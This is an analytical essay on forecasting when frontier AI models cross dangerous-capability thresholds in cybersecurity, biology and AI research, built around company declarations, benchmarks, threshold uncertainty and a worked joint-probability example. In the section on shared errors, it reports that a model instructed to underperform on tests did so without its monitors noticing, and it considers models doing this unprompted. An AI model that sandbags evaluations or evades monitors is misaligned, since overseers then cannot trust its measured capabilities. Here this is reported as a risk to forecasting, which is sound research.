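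| June 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | CB-1; CB-2 not crossed, less clearly than before | No threshold | – |
| August 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | – | Critical not ruled out | – |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | High | Critical | Below High |
| September 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | CB-1; CB-2 not crossed | No threshold | – |
| September 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 | CB-1 | No threshold | – |
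| November 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.2 | CB-2 not crossed | No threshold | – |

The 2025 entry for Anthropic comes from a summary of the Claude Opus 4 *System card*. The June entry comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic held its September judgement on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". The last two rows come from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 and its November assessment of Mythos 5.2.

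The table has no row for Google because reaching one of its alert thresholds means only that a model may be approaching a critical level. As a rough indication of where Google stood, its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro gives a score of 0% on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long, multi-stage attacks. Mythos Preview later scored 29%.

The declarations clustered within biology, where both companies began treating models as dangerous at the lower level in 2025. But the planner cares about timing across fields, and there the declarations were spread out. OpenAI declared High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and Critical seven months later, while no assessment in the table found that a model had crossed an AI research threshold.

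Spread-out dates don't show that the fields are independent. If one general ability governed all three fields but the thresholds required different amounts of it, the crossings would come one after another even if forecast errors were perfectly correlated. Bunched dates wouldn't show much either, because companies assess every field when they release a major model. A proper test would compare each date with a forecast, and the closest thing available to that is the survey of OpenAI's risk levels in the last section.

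Comparing fields within a single model avoids the problem of dates. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of predicting which virus shells will assemble properly, Astra scored 0.528 and its predecessor 0.529. Two other tests of biological design showed gains of 0.02 and 0.10, on scales where 1 is roughly a perfect score. Astra improved a lot in cyber but only a little in biological design, which is some evidence for domain shocks.

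### An index as evidence about AI research

Anthropic's automated tests no longer help it decide whether a model has crossed the AI research threshold, because Mythos Preview and the models just before it exceeded the top human scores. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic relied mainly on the judgement of a senior official, who drew on how staff used the model every day and concluded that it was not close to replacing the company's researchers. One of 18 staff surveyed thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer.

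Anthropic also tracks the pace of progress with the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The AECI combines the scores of about 300 models on hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Analysts fit a line with one bend to the scores of Anthropic's record-setting models and divide the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio near 1 would be good evidence that AI is not speeding up research much. A high ratio is only a reason to look for the cause, because more staff or computing power could also produce it.

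For Mythos Preview the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the line bends. A doubling meets Anthropic's threshold only if AI is responsible, and the company gave four reasons for thinking that AI was not:

- Staff said in interviews that the main advances came from human researchers, without significant help from AI.
- The index reflects the work that went into Mythos Preview, so it can't show what the model will contribute to its successors.
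- Several early reports of major discoveries by the model looked smaller on inspection.
- Staff felt about four times as productive with the model, but Anthropic estimates that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times as large.

The first reason is the most direct, but Anthropic admits it is also the hardest to substantiate in public. The fourth can be made more exact by assuming that progress rises as a power of productivity. If a 40-fold productivity gain doubles progress, the exponent is 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds progress up by about 30%. With an exponent of 0.5, a fourfold gain would double progress, and Mythos Preview would have met the threshold. A forecaster could therefore predict every benchmark score correctly and still get this declaration wrong by assuming the wrong exponent.

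### Was Mythos Preview a surprise in one field?

Mythos Preview looked like a domain shock in cybersecurity. In Anthropic's test of exploiting known flaws in the Firefox browser, it reliably built working attacks from four bugs, while Claude Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably. Anthropic restricted access to the model largely because of these skills, although its policy didn't require this. A forecast of whether Anthropic would declare a cyber threshold crossed would have missed this jump in capability.

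Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding flaws from exploiting them. On Epoch AI's cyber index, which mostly measures exploitation, the version of Mythos Preview released in April was about seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. An earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5, which explains some of the public disagreement about whether there had been a leap.

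The gain in finding flaws is less clear. According to the July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with that budget. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Its practical advantage may be that it raised fewer false alarms in other software, which saves people time.

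How much of the cyber jump did general capability already predict? Anthropic's slope ratios allow a rough answer. A company that works at k times its old pace for m months ends up (k − 1) × m months ahead of its old trend. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the system card, lists the ratio for each possible bend. If Anthropic dated its models by their release, the results are:

| Where the line bends | Months before Mythos Preview | Slope ratio | Months ahead of trend |
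|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 | 2.00 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.86 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 4.28 | 7 |

Mythos Preview, then, was already four to seven months ahead of Anthropic's own trend in general capability. The two trends cover different models, and Anthropic warns of large error bars, but general capability could account for most or even all of the model's seven-month lead in cyber. The blogger Zvi reaches a similar view through a different argument in *Claude Mythos #3*. He argues that the model fits the old trend after accounting for its larger size and the time elapsed, and that the real break was the renewed ability to build larger models, which would be a shared shock.

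A purely general surprise should have appeared in biology too, but it appeared there only weakly. Mythos Preview raised the score on the virology test from 48% to 57%, a gain of 0.37 logits. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known software flaws, it raised the score from 67% to 83%, a gain of 0.88 logits. CyberGym scores may rise faster for the same gain in general capability. Still, graders in a trial of planning catastrophic biological scenarios found the results consistent with earlier models. There was probably a large unexpected gain shared across domains and a smaller additional one specific to cyber.

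The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also describes the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

Developers can also cause domain shocks on purpose. Zvi's *Claude Opus 5* describes that model as close to Claude Fable 5 on many practical tasks but weaker at cyberattacks and biological threats, partly because Anthropic avoided the relevant training. If that practice spreads, general capability will be a less reliable predictor of when models reach either threshold.

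### Biology in the exam and in the laboratory

In biology, a model can score high on a test well before it has the ability that the score is meant to indicate. *AI and Biological Risk* reports that by 2025 OpenAI's o3 had scored 43.8% on the virology test, against an average of 22.1% for expert virologists. That is well above the 31% that OpenAI uses as its sign of danger.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models helped beginners in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

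Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The difference closest to significance was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. Participants with AI also tended to get further through the procedures. But the models often gave wrong sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

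The trial had only nine successes in total, so it can't rule out a useful effect. The interval for the main result runs from about a quarter of the control group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The result still suggests that these models could help a novice in the lab less than you would expect from models that beat experts on an exam. Models are now much stronger, so the trial is better evidence about how scores relate to danger than about what today's models can do.

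### Giving the threshold a distribution

A planner can include all this by treating the score at which a threshold is met as uncertain. Write S for next year's score on some capability scale and L for the score at which the threshold is really met. The field crosses if S is greater than L. If both have normal distributions and are independent, then:

P(cross) = Φ( (mean of S − mean of L) / √(s² + t²) )

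Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, s is the standard deviation of the score forecast, and t is the standard deviation of L. If s is 5 points and L is known to be 4.2 points above the central forecast, the chance of crossing is 20%. If L has the same average but a standard deviation of 5 points, the chance rises to 28%. Uncertainty about L moves the probability toward 50%, so leaving it out understates the chance of crossing a threshold above the central forecast.

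The four biology tests give a rough idea of how large t might be. On the logit scale, counting refusals as correct, Astra was 1.3 above the indicative threshold in virology troubleshooting and 0.3 below it for published protocols. The standard deviation of these gaps across the four tests is about 0.75 logits, although all four thresholds are meant to indicate the same level. Companies also sometimes use different thresholds for the same test. On the virology test, Anthropic uses the experts' average of 22%, while OpenAI uses their 80th percentile of 31%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because all four are written tests and the laboratory trial casts doubt on written tests in general.

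The link error is how far L turns out to be from its expected value. What matters for joint crossings is the correlation between the margins, S − L, in two fields. If score errors are independent of link errors, it is:

correlation of margins = (s² × ρ + t² × κ) / (s² + t²)

Here ρ is the correlation between score errors, and κ (kappa) is the correlation between link errors. Suppose s is 5 points, t is 5.8 and ρ is 0.7. The correlation between the margins is then 0.3 if the link errors are independent (κ = 0) and 0.7 if κ is 0.7. For the planner's three 20% forecasts, the chance of all three crossing is again 2.9% at the lower correlation and 8.0% at the higher one. A forecaster who measured ρ perfectly but ignored κ could therefore get this chance wrong by almost a factor of three.

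### Why link errors may be shared

OpenAI and Anthropic both use virology questions from SecureBio, biological design tasks from Dyno Therapeutics and cyber tests from Irregular. If the virology questions make models look more helpful in the laboratory than they are, both companies will declare a danger level too early. A shared error like this mostly links declarations in one field across companies, so it matters more for forecasting whether any company crosses a danger level than for forecasting the planner's three fields.

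Poor elicitation, the failure to draw out a model's full ability, affects all fields at once. OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound because better prompting, longer runs or further training could raise them. Anthropic found that a software bug had limited models to 200,000 tokens of context in its research tests, though some could use a million. Models might also deliberately underperform. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on tests, it could do so without its monitors noticing. A model that did this unprompted could lower its scores in cyber, biology and AI research together.

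Policy changes can move the threshold itself. In April 2026 Anthropic conceded that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave expert teams the "significant help" that CB-2 described, and it expected to revise the wording. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, records the change. A model now meets the threshold only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but it raised L for anyone who had forecast the literal wording. A company that became more or less cautious overall could move all its thresholds in the same direction.

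### Declared dates can be late or early

Tests usually show the least that a model can do, so a company may notice a crossing only some time afterwards. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model this delay. In the simplest version of their model, where tests are equally sensitive at every level of danger, the chance that they have revealed a crossing is:

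P(detected) = 1 − exp(−r × d)

Here d is how far the model's true capability is past the threshold, and r is the sensitivity of the tests. If r is 0.2 per ECI point, the chance of detection is 63% once capability is five points past the threshold. The average lag is also five points, or about four months at the recent pace of 14 points a year. If tests hit their ceilings in every field in the same fast year, r falls in every field and the declarations all come late at the same time.

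Some of the delay is administrative. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the company published its assessment. OpenAI declared Astra Critical 25 days after it was first unable to rule that level out. Zvi agreed with Anthropic in November that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, but doubted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that such tests would catch a sudden jump in advance.

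Precaution can have the opposite effect, making the declared date earlier than the real crossing. This may be true of Astra, because OpenAI says that further laboratory studies may reverse its decision to treat the model as High in biology. A planner funding response teams needs to forecast the capability, while one who wants to know when a company's extra safeguards will take effect should forecast the declaration. The two forecasts need different distributions for L.

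## Building a joint forecast, with a worked example

A planner may have a distribution for next year's score in each field, and another for the score at which each threshold is actually met. The planner still has to combine the fields. Forecasters have already built several parts of a joint forecast, but they report one benchmark or skill at a time, so they don't give the probability that AI crosses several thresholds in the same year.

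### Three approaches already in use

The simplest approach is to fit a separate curve to each benchmark. TakeOverBench's *Benchmarks* page does this for nine dangerous capabilities, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI development. It fits an S-curve to each benchmark's past records, or an exponential curve if the measure has no ceiling, and starts the projection from the latest record.

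TakeOverBench also describes several takeover scenarios and links each one to the capabilities it would require. A scenario that needs several capabilities at once is a joint event, and we can't get its probability from separate curves. Old scores cause another problem. In April 2026, five of the nine scores were at least six months old, and the page listed 55% for Cybench although the record had reached 82% by the end of 2025. A curve that starts from an old score is too low, so if many scores are old, many projections will be too low together, for a reason unrelated to how fast AI is improving.

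Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, put a measure of general capability between the date and the benchmark. For their main forecast they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. A straight line predicts the best rating at a given date, and an S-curve converts the rating to a benchmark score:

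rating = c × date + d

score = S-curve(e × rating + f)

They fitted the line only to record-setting models because they wanted to predict the frontier. They fitted the S-curve to all models, assuming that capability and score are related in the same way for record-setting models and the rest.

To choose this method, they backtested six versions on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each version to the earliest group and predicted the next, then added that group to the data and predicted the one after. The typical errors for record-setting models, in percentage points, were:

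| Intermediate measure | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component of scores | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The principal component did best, but it requires benchmark scores that many frontier models lack, while nearly all of them have an Arena rating. Some of the test windows were only two months long, so these errors are a poor guide to the accuracy of a forecast one year ahead.

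Pimpale and colleagues' real forecasts for January 2026 were 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 66% on Cybench, assuming the best available agent software. The records at the end of 2025 were 80.9% and 82%, which are 0.46 logits below the first forecast and 0.85 above the second. The AI Digest survey of 421 people missed in the same directions, by slightly more. Since a statistical method and a survey made similar errors, the cause seems to lie in the two benchmarks rather than in how the forecasts were made.

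Agent software was a large source of uncertainty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the team's simple setup and 62% with the best public one, a difference of 1.2 logits. Better agent software could raise scores in cyber and AI research together, so it belongs in the shared shock.

The method could produce a joint forecast if it passed each simulated rating through every benchmark's S-curve. Pimpale and colleagues instead published a separate distribution for each benchmark.

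An index from September 2026 measures four abilities instead of one: abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long agentic tasks, and older question-answering tests. A model's expected score on each benchmark depends on a weighted sum of its four abilities. The index predicts left-out scores much better than a single-number version.

It also shows how little data there is for a richer model. Only 6% of model-benchmark pairs have a score. To help the fit converge on one solution, its builders assumed that human experts are at least as good as average people at every skill, and that each new model in a family probably improves on the last. Even then, six of the ten runs reached one solution and four reached another. The two solutions rate human experts differently on agentic tasks, which shifts the forecast dates for models matching them by months or years. The index's uncertainty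 intervals are also wider than the observed scores justify.

A weighted sum lets strength in one skill make up for weakness in another. That may be reasonable for an exam, but making a pathogen takes knowledge, planning and laboratory technique, and a model that helps with only one of these may not be much use. The builders tried a version in which a benchmark requires every skill at once, but the fit did not converge.

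### Choosing benchmarks and transforming the scores

The planner can borrow from all three approaches, starting with the choice of benchmarks. Each field needs several benchmarks, preferably in different formats, with room for scores to rise. Many well-known tests have no room left. By the ECI formula, a model with an ECI of 188 would score about 97% on WeirdML and over 99.9% on ARC-AGI, so neither would help much to distinguish an ordinary year from an extraordinary one.

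Scores then go onto the logit scale, where a perfect score is infinite. Epoch AI avoids infinities by clipping, which means treating any score above 99.9% as 99.9%. Tim H (2026) warns in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of cut-off affects the index. In logits, 99.9% is 6.9 and 99% is 4.6. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, that difference amounts to 11 ECI points, or more than nine months of progress at the recent pace. It's safer to drop a benchmark once the leading models score close to 100%.

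Noise also varies with the score. In Epoch AI's current method, a benchmark's scores scatter around the expected score μ with this standard deviation:

standard deviation = 2 × σ × √(μ × (1 − μ))

Each benchmark has its own σ. If σ is 0.1, scores scatter by 10 percentage points around an expected 50% and by 6 points around an expected 90%. In logits, the scatter is larger at 90% (about 0.67) than at 50% (0.4), so the same logit difference between actual and expected scores deserves less weight near the top of a test.

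### Fitting shared and field factors

Next, the planner fits one factor that affects every benchmark and a separate factor for each field. There is probably too little data to estimate more than one shared factor, as the trouble with the four-axis index suggests.

The shared factor should not absorb what the forecaster already knows. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that the dominant factor in ordinary factor models of benchmark scores seems to be a proxy for model size. Kearns built a model in which size helps determine a few capabilities, which in turn determine the scores, with allowance for measurement error. This model predicted results on unseen benchmarks better than an approach based on principal components. The forecaster should likewise put the expected effect of next year's training runs into the central forecast.

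For the field factors, Epoch AI has separate indices for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity, but not biology. These indices all rise at the general pace by construction, so the planner has to judge separately whether one field is growing faster. Epoch AI's *FAQ* also notes that a highly specialised model may get a low score on the general index, the ECI, despite being very capable in its own field. A model built only to find software flaws could therefore cross a cyber threshold without setting an ECI record.

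### Estimating forecast errors from past dates

The factors describe how scores vary across models. To measure forecast errors, the planner has to fit the whole model using only the data available on some earlier date, forecast a year ahead from that date, and record the error in each field.

Epoch AI's list of record-setting models is long enough for a crude test of straight-line forecasts. In the summer of 2024, a forecaster could have fitted a line to the records from GPT-4 (March 2023) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024). That line would have predicted 131 for 7 August 2025, 19 points below the record of 150 that GPT-5 set that day. A forecaster who fitted a line to the reasoning models up to GPT-5 in August 2025 would have expected 162.0 on 9 June 2026, the day Claude Fable 5 came out and scored 162.5.

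Misses of 19 points and half a point look more like the results of two years, only one of which had a change in the pace of progress, than like two draws from the same bell curve. This supports the fast-or-slow mixture described earlier.

A proper backtest should use the scores as they stood at the time, and these two lines don't. Epoch AI recalculates its index as results arrive. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, while Epoch AI's newsletter of 23 October 2026 lists it at 166. Epoch AI also changed its statistical method in November (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). Revisions like these can make a forecast look wrong when it wasn't, and because they affect the whole index, the error would look like a shared shock.

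Making a one-year forecast from every month adds little independent data, because two forecasts that start a month apart share eleven of their twelve months. If surprises arrive evenly through the year, the errors of those two forecasts have a correlation of about 0.92. Only two full, non-overlapping years have passed since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024.

### Shrinking the correlations

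Correlations estimated from so few periods will be wild, so the planner should pull them toward a sensible starting value. This is called shrinkage:

shrunk correlation = w × estimate + (1 − w) × starting value

A simple choice for the weight is w = n / (n + m), where n is the number of separate periods in the backtest and m is the number of periods of evidence the starting value counts as. Suppose two periods give an estimate of 0.9 and the planner counts a starting value of 0.5 as six periods. Then w is 0.25 and the weighted average is 0.6. The mixed evidence from the 2025 survey justifies a starting value somewhere in the middle of the range.

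Shrinkage can also repair sets of correlations that are impossible together. If cyber and biology errors have a correlation of 0.9, and so do biology and AI research errors, then cyber and AI research errors must have a correlation of at least 0.62. A forecaster who estimates each pair from different data might get zero for that last pair, and no joint distribution has those three correlations. Moving all three halfway to 0.5 gives 0.7, 0.7 and 0.25, which is possible.

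The remaining steps are to allow for extreme years, add uncertainty about the thresholds, run the simulation, and inspect the results. They are easier to follow with numbers.

### An illustrative forecast for three fields

The example forecasts the frontier in November 2027, one year after the record ECI was 174. All its inputs are illustrative. The thresholds are invented and don't correspond to any company's danger level.

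Each field starts at 174 and has a central forecast of 188, a gain of 14 points. The shared shock has a standard deviation of 5 points, and each field's own shock has a standard deviation of 4 points. The thresholds are 185 for cyber, 188 for biology and 191 for AI research.

The size of the shared shock is a judgement. Epoch AI's 90% interval for a record-setting model at the end of 2026 runs from 166 to 176, which implies a standard deviation of about 3 if the recent trend continues. The standard deviation should be larger for a forecast made a full year ahead with some doubt about the trend. For the size of the field shocks, one guide is Lee's scores for GPT-6 Astra, which are 166 overall, 170 in maths and 164 in software engineering. A careful forecaster would have predicted some of those gaps, which is a reason to make the field shocks smaller, but cyber and biology are harder to measure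 than maths, so 4 points seems reasonable.

The total variance in each field is 25 + 16 = 41, so the standard deviation is 6.4 points. The correlation between any two fields' errors is 25/41, or 0.61. The cyber threshold is 3 points below the central forecast, so cyber has a 68% chance of crossing it. Biology has a 50% chance of crossing its threshold, and AI research has a 32% chance.

To get the chance that all three cross, hold the shared shock fixed. The fields are then independent, and their chances can be multiplied:

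| Shared shock | Cyber | Biology | AI research | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 points | 31% | 11% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 0 | 77% | 50% | 23% | 9% |
| +5 points | 98% | 89% | 69% | 60% |
| +10 points | 99.9% | 99% | 96% | 95% |

Then average the last column over every possible shared shock, weighting each by its probability:

P(all three) = ∫ φ(z) × Φ((5z + 3)/4) × Φ(5z/4) × Φ((5z − 3)/4) dz

Here z is the shared shock in standard deviations, φ is the bell curve and Φ is its cumulative distribution function. Each Φ term is one field's chance of crossing when the shared shock is 5z points. The integral comes to 23.8%, while multiplying the three marginal forecasts gives only 10.9%.

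The thresholds are symmetric around 188, so the chance that none is crossed is also 23.8%, and the chance that at least one is crossed is 76.2%. If the crossings were independent, the chance of at least one would be 89.1%.

Simulation can give the same answers without the integral. Each run draws one shared shock and three field shocks, adds the shared shock and each field's own shock to 188, and checks the three totals against their thresholds. With 100,000 runs, the random error in the 23.8% is about 0.1 percentage points, far smaller than the uncertainty in any of the inputs. Simulation is also easier once the model includes regimes, uncertain thresholds or effects of one field on another.

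### What one crossing implies for the others

If cyber crosses its threshold, the chance that AI research crosses its own rises from 32% to 43%. If AI research crosses, the chance that cyber does rises from 68% to 91%. The correlation is the same in both directions, but cyber's threshold is easier to reach. Cyber often crosses without a large shared shock, so its crossing is weak evidence of one. AI research has to score 3 points above the central forecast to cross, and a shared shock large enough to cause that usually pushes cyber over its lower threshold too.

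If cyber and biology both cross their thresholds, the probability that AI research crosses its own rises to 55%. If cyber crosses but biology doesn't, that probability falls to 22%, below its starting value. A planner who learns that cyber has crossed should therefore check whether biology has too before warning about AI research.

### Adding a fast year

Under a normal distribution, a miss like the one in 2024–2025 is almost impossible. With a shared standard deviation of 5 points, the shared shock would exceed 18.7 points about once in 11,000 years. A Student-t distribution would make such misses more likely, but its heavier tails would make little difference in this example because all the thresholds are within half a standard deviation of the central forecast. Adding a fast regime would change the forecast more.

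Suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared gain is centred on 28 points instead of 14. Epoch AI's data, which go back to December 2021, show one precedent, the acceleration of 2024. One such change in about five years is weak support for 20%, but 0% would be harder to defend.

| | Bell curve only | With a 20% chance of a fast year | Same marginals as the fast-year model, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
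| Cyber | 68% | 74% | 74% |
| Biology | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| AI research | 32% | 45% | 45% |
| All three | 24% | 38% | 20% |
| None | 24% | 19% | 6% |

The chance of all three rises by 14 percentage points. Most of this comes from the higher marginal probabilities, since a one-factor model with those marginals and the old correlation of 0.61 gives 35%. The rest comes from stronger dependence, because the possibility of a fast year raises the standard deviation of the shared gain from 5 to 7.5 points and the overall correlation from 0.61 to 0.78. A shared shock above 18.7 points now has a probability of about 3.5%.

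The chance that nothing crosses falls only from 24% to 19%. Fast years almost never end without a crossing, but four years in five are still ordinary, and the chance of no crossing in those years is unchanged.

### Which conclusions depend on the correlation

Nobody knows that the correlation is 0.61. To see how much this matters, we can go back to the bell-curve version, hold the marginal forecasts at 68%, 50% and 32%, and change only the split between shared and field shocks:

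| Correlation | At least one | All three | AI research, if cyber crosses | AI research crosses, cyber doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 11% | 32% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 83% | 17% | 37% | 6% |
| 0.61 | 76% | 24% | 43% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 69% | 31% | 47% | 0.1% |

At least one crossing is likely in every row, so a planner can decide to fund one response team without knowing the correlation. The case for preparing to handle three emergencies at once depends much more on the correlation, because the probability of needing to do so nearly triples from the top row to the bottom. The last column is the most sensitive to it. A plan that relies on a cyber crossing as advance warning for AI research would fail one year in ten under independence and almost never at a correlation of 0.9.

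The central forecast matters even more than the correlation. If the forecast gain is 17 ECI points instead of 14, the chance of all three crossings rises from 24% to 42%, a bigger change than moving the correlation from 0.3 to 0.9 makes. Three ECI points are about eleven weeks of progress at the recent pace. Extra time is therefore probably better spent on the trend and the thresholds than on the correlation.

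### Adding uncertainty about the thresholds

So far the example has treated the thresholds as known scores, but in practice they are uncertain. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them met the standard expected of an employee, including the two models at the top of the ECI. A planner who had guessed that a model with a record ECI could replace research staff would have set the threshold too low.

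Suppose each threshold has a standard deviation of 5 points around its stated value, and these link errors are independent. The marginal forecasts move toward 50%, becoming 64%, 50% and 36%, and the chance of crossing all three thresholds falls from 24% to 20%. If the link errors are instead as strongly correlated as the scores, that chance is 25%.

### Inspecting the simulations

The last step before publishing is to run the conditional test that exposed the trouble with New Jersey and Alaska in the 2020 election forecast. Here is what different cyber scores imply for biology, whose central forecast is 188 in an ordinary year:

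| Cyber score | Average biology score, bell curve only | Average biology score, with fast years |
|---|---|---|
| 178 | 182 | 182 |
| 188 | 188 | 188 |
| 198 | 194 | 196 |
| 208 | 200 | 205 |

Under the bell curve, 61% of a cyber surprise carries over to biology, regardless of its size. If the model includes fast years, a larger share of a huge cyber surprise carries over, because a cyber score of 208 means a 96% chance that the year was fast.

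Whether the right-hand column is believable depends on what could lift the cyber frontier by 34 points in a year. If the most likely cause is a general breakthrough, the column is reasonable. If it is a company training a specialist model on millions of software flaws, biology should hardly move, and the forecast needs heavier tails on the cyber shock. If the model includes both explanations, moderate cyber surprises could carry over to biology more or less than extreme ones, depending on the relative odds of the two explanations. No backtest can settle this with the available data, so the planner should write down the reasoning and let others criticize it.

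The model also leaves out any speed-up from automated research. Suppose AI research crosses early enough to add 4 points to cyber and biology by the end of the year. The chance that all three cross then rises from 24% to 30%, while the chance that none do stays the same, because the extra points arrive only after AI research has crossed. Raising the correlation can't reproduce this result, since that would also make it more likely that none cross.

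### Scoring the forecast afterwards

Scoring each field separately can't show whether the joint forecast captured how the fields move together, because the independent version has the same marginals and gets the same scores. Statisticians have several scores for joint forecasts, and lower is better on all of those below.

The joint log score is −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecast gave to the combination of outcomes that occurred, so lower scores are better. Each of the three fields either crosses its threshold or doesn't, which gives eight possible combinations. If all three cross, the illustrative bell-curve forecast scores −ln(0.238) = 1.44 and the version that treats the fields as independent scores 2.22. If only cyber crosses, the independent version does slightly better, scoring 1.46 against 1.64.

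If the correlation really is 0.61, the joint forecast gains an average of 0.19 a year in log score over the independent one. At that rate, it would take nearly sixteen years to build the total lead of ln(20), or about 3.0, that corresponds to 20-to-1 evidence. Scoring the three index values instead of the crossings raises the average gain to 0.54 a year and shortens the wait to five or six years, because it uses information that the crossings leave out. For example, scores of 184 and 160 both count as "cyber did not cross", even though they are far apart.

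The log score is awkward because it becomes infinite if even one outcome occurs that the forecast gave zero probability. For index values, it also requires a probability density, which a file of simulations doesn't directly provide.

The energy score works straight from simulations:

energy score = average distance from simulation to outcome − ½ × average distance between two simulations

Each simulation is a point with three coordinates, one for each field, and distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between points. The first term rewards simulations that land near the outcome. The second term stops a forecaster from doing well by making every simulation identical. The energy score is good at detecting a forecast centred in the wrong place, but it changes little when the forecast gets the dependence between fields wrong. In the illustrative example, ignoring a correlation of 0.61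 makes the expected energy score only 2% worse, which would be too small a difference to distinguish from noise in a few years' results.

The variogram score looks at the gaps between fields:

variogram score = sum over pairs of (actual gap − average simulated gap)²

A gap is the absolute difference between two fields' scores (some versions raise it to a power first). In the example, the average gap is 4.5 points if the errors have a correlation of 0.61 and 7.2 points if they are independent. Ignoring the correlation makes the expected variogram score 63% worse, so the mistake shows up far sooner in this score than in the energy score.

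But the variogram score doesn't detect errors that shift all the fields equally. If every index comes in 20 points above forecast, the gaps between them are unchanged and the forecaster still scores well. Likewise, a forecast with a shared shock of 5 points scores the same as one with a shared shock of 50, as long as their field shocks match. The planner can catch these errors by also scoring the forecast for the average of the three indices. The shared shock accounts for 82% of the variance of that average, so that is where a bad misjudgment of its size should show up first.
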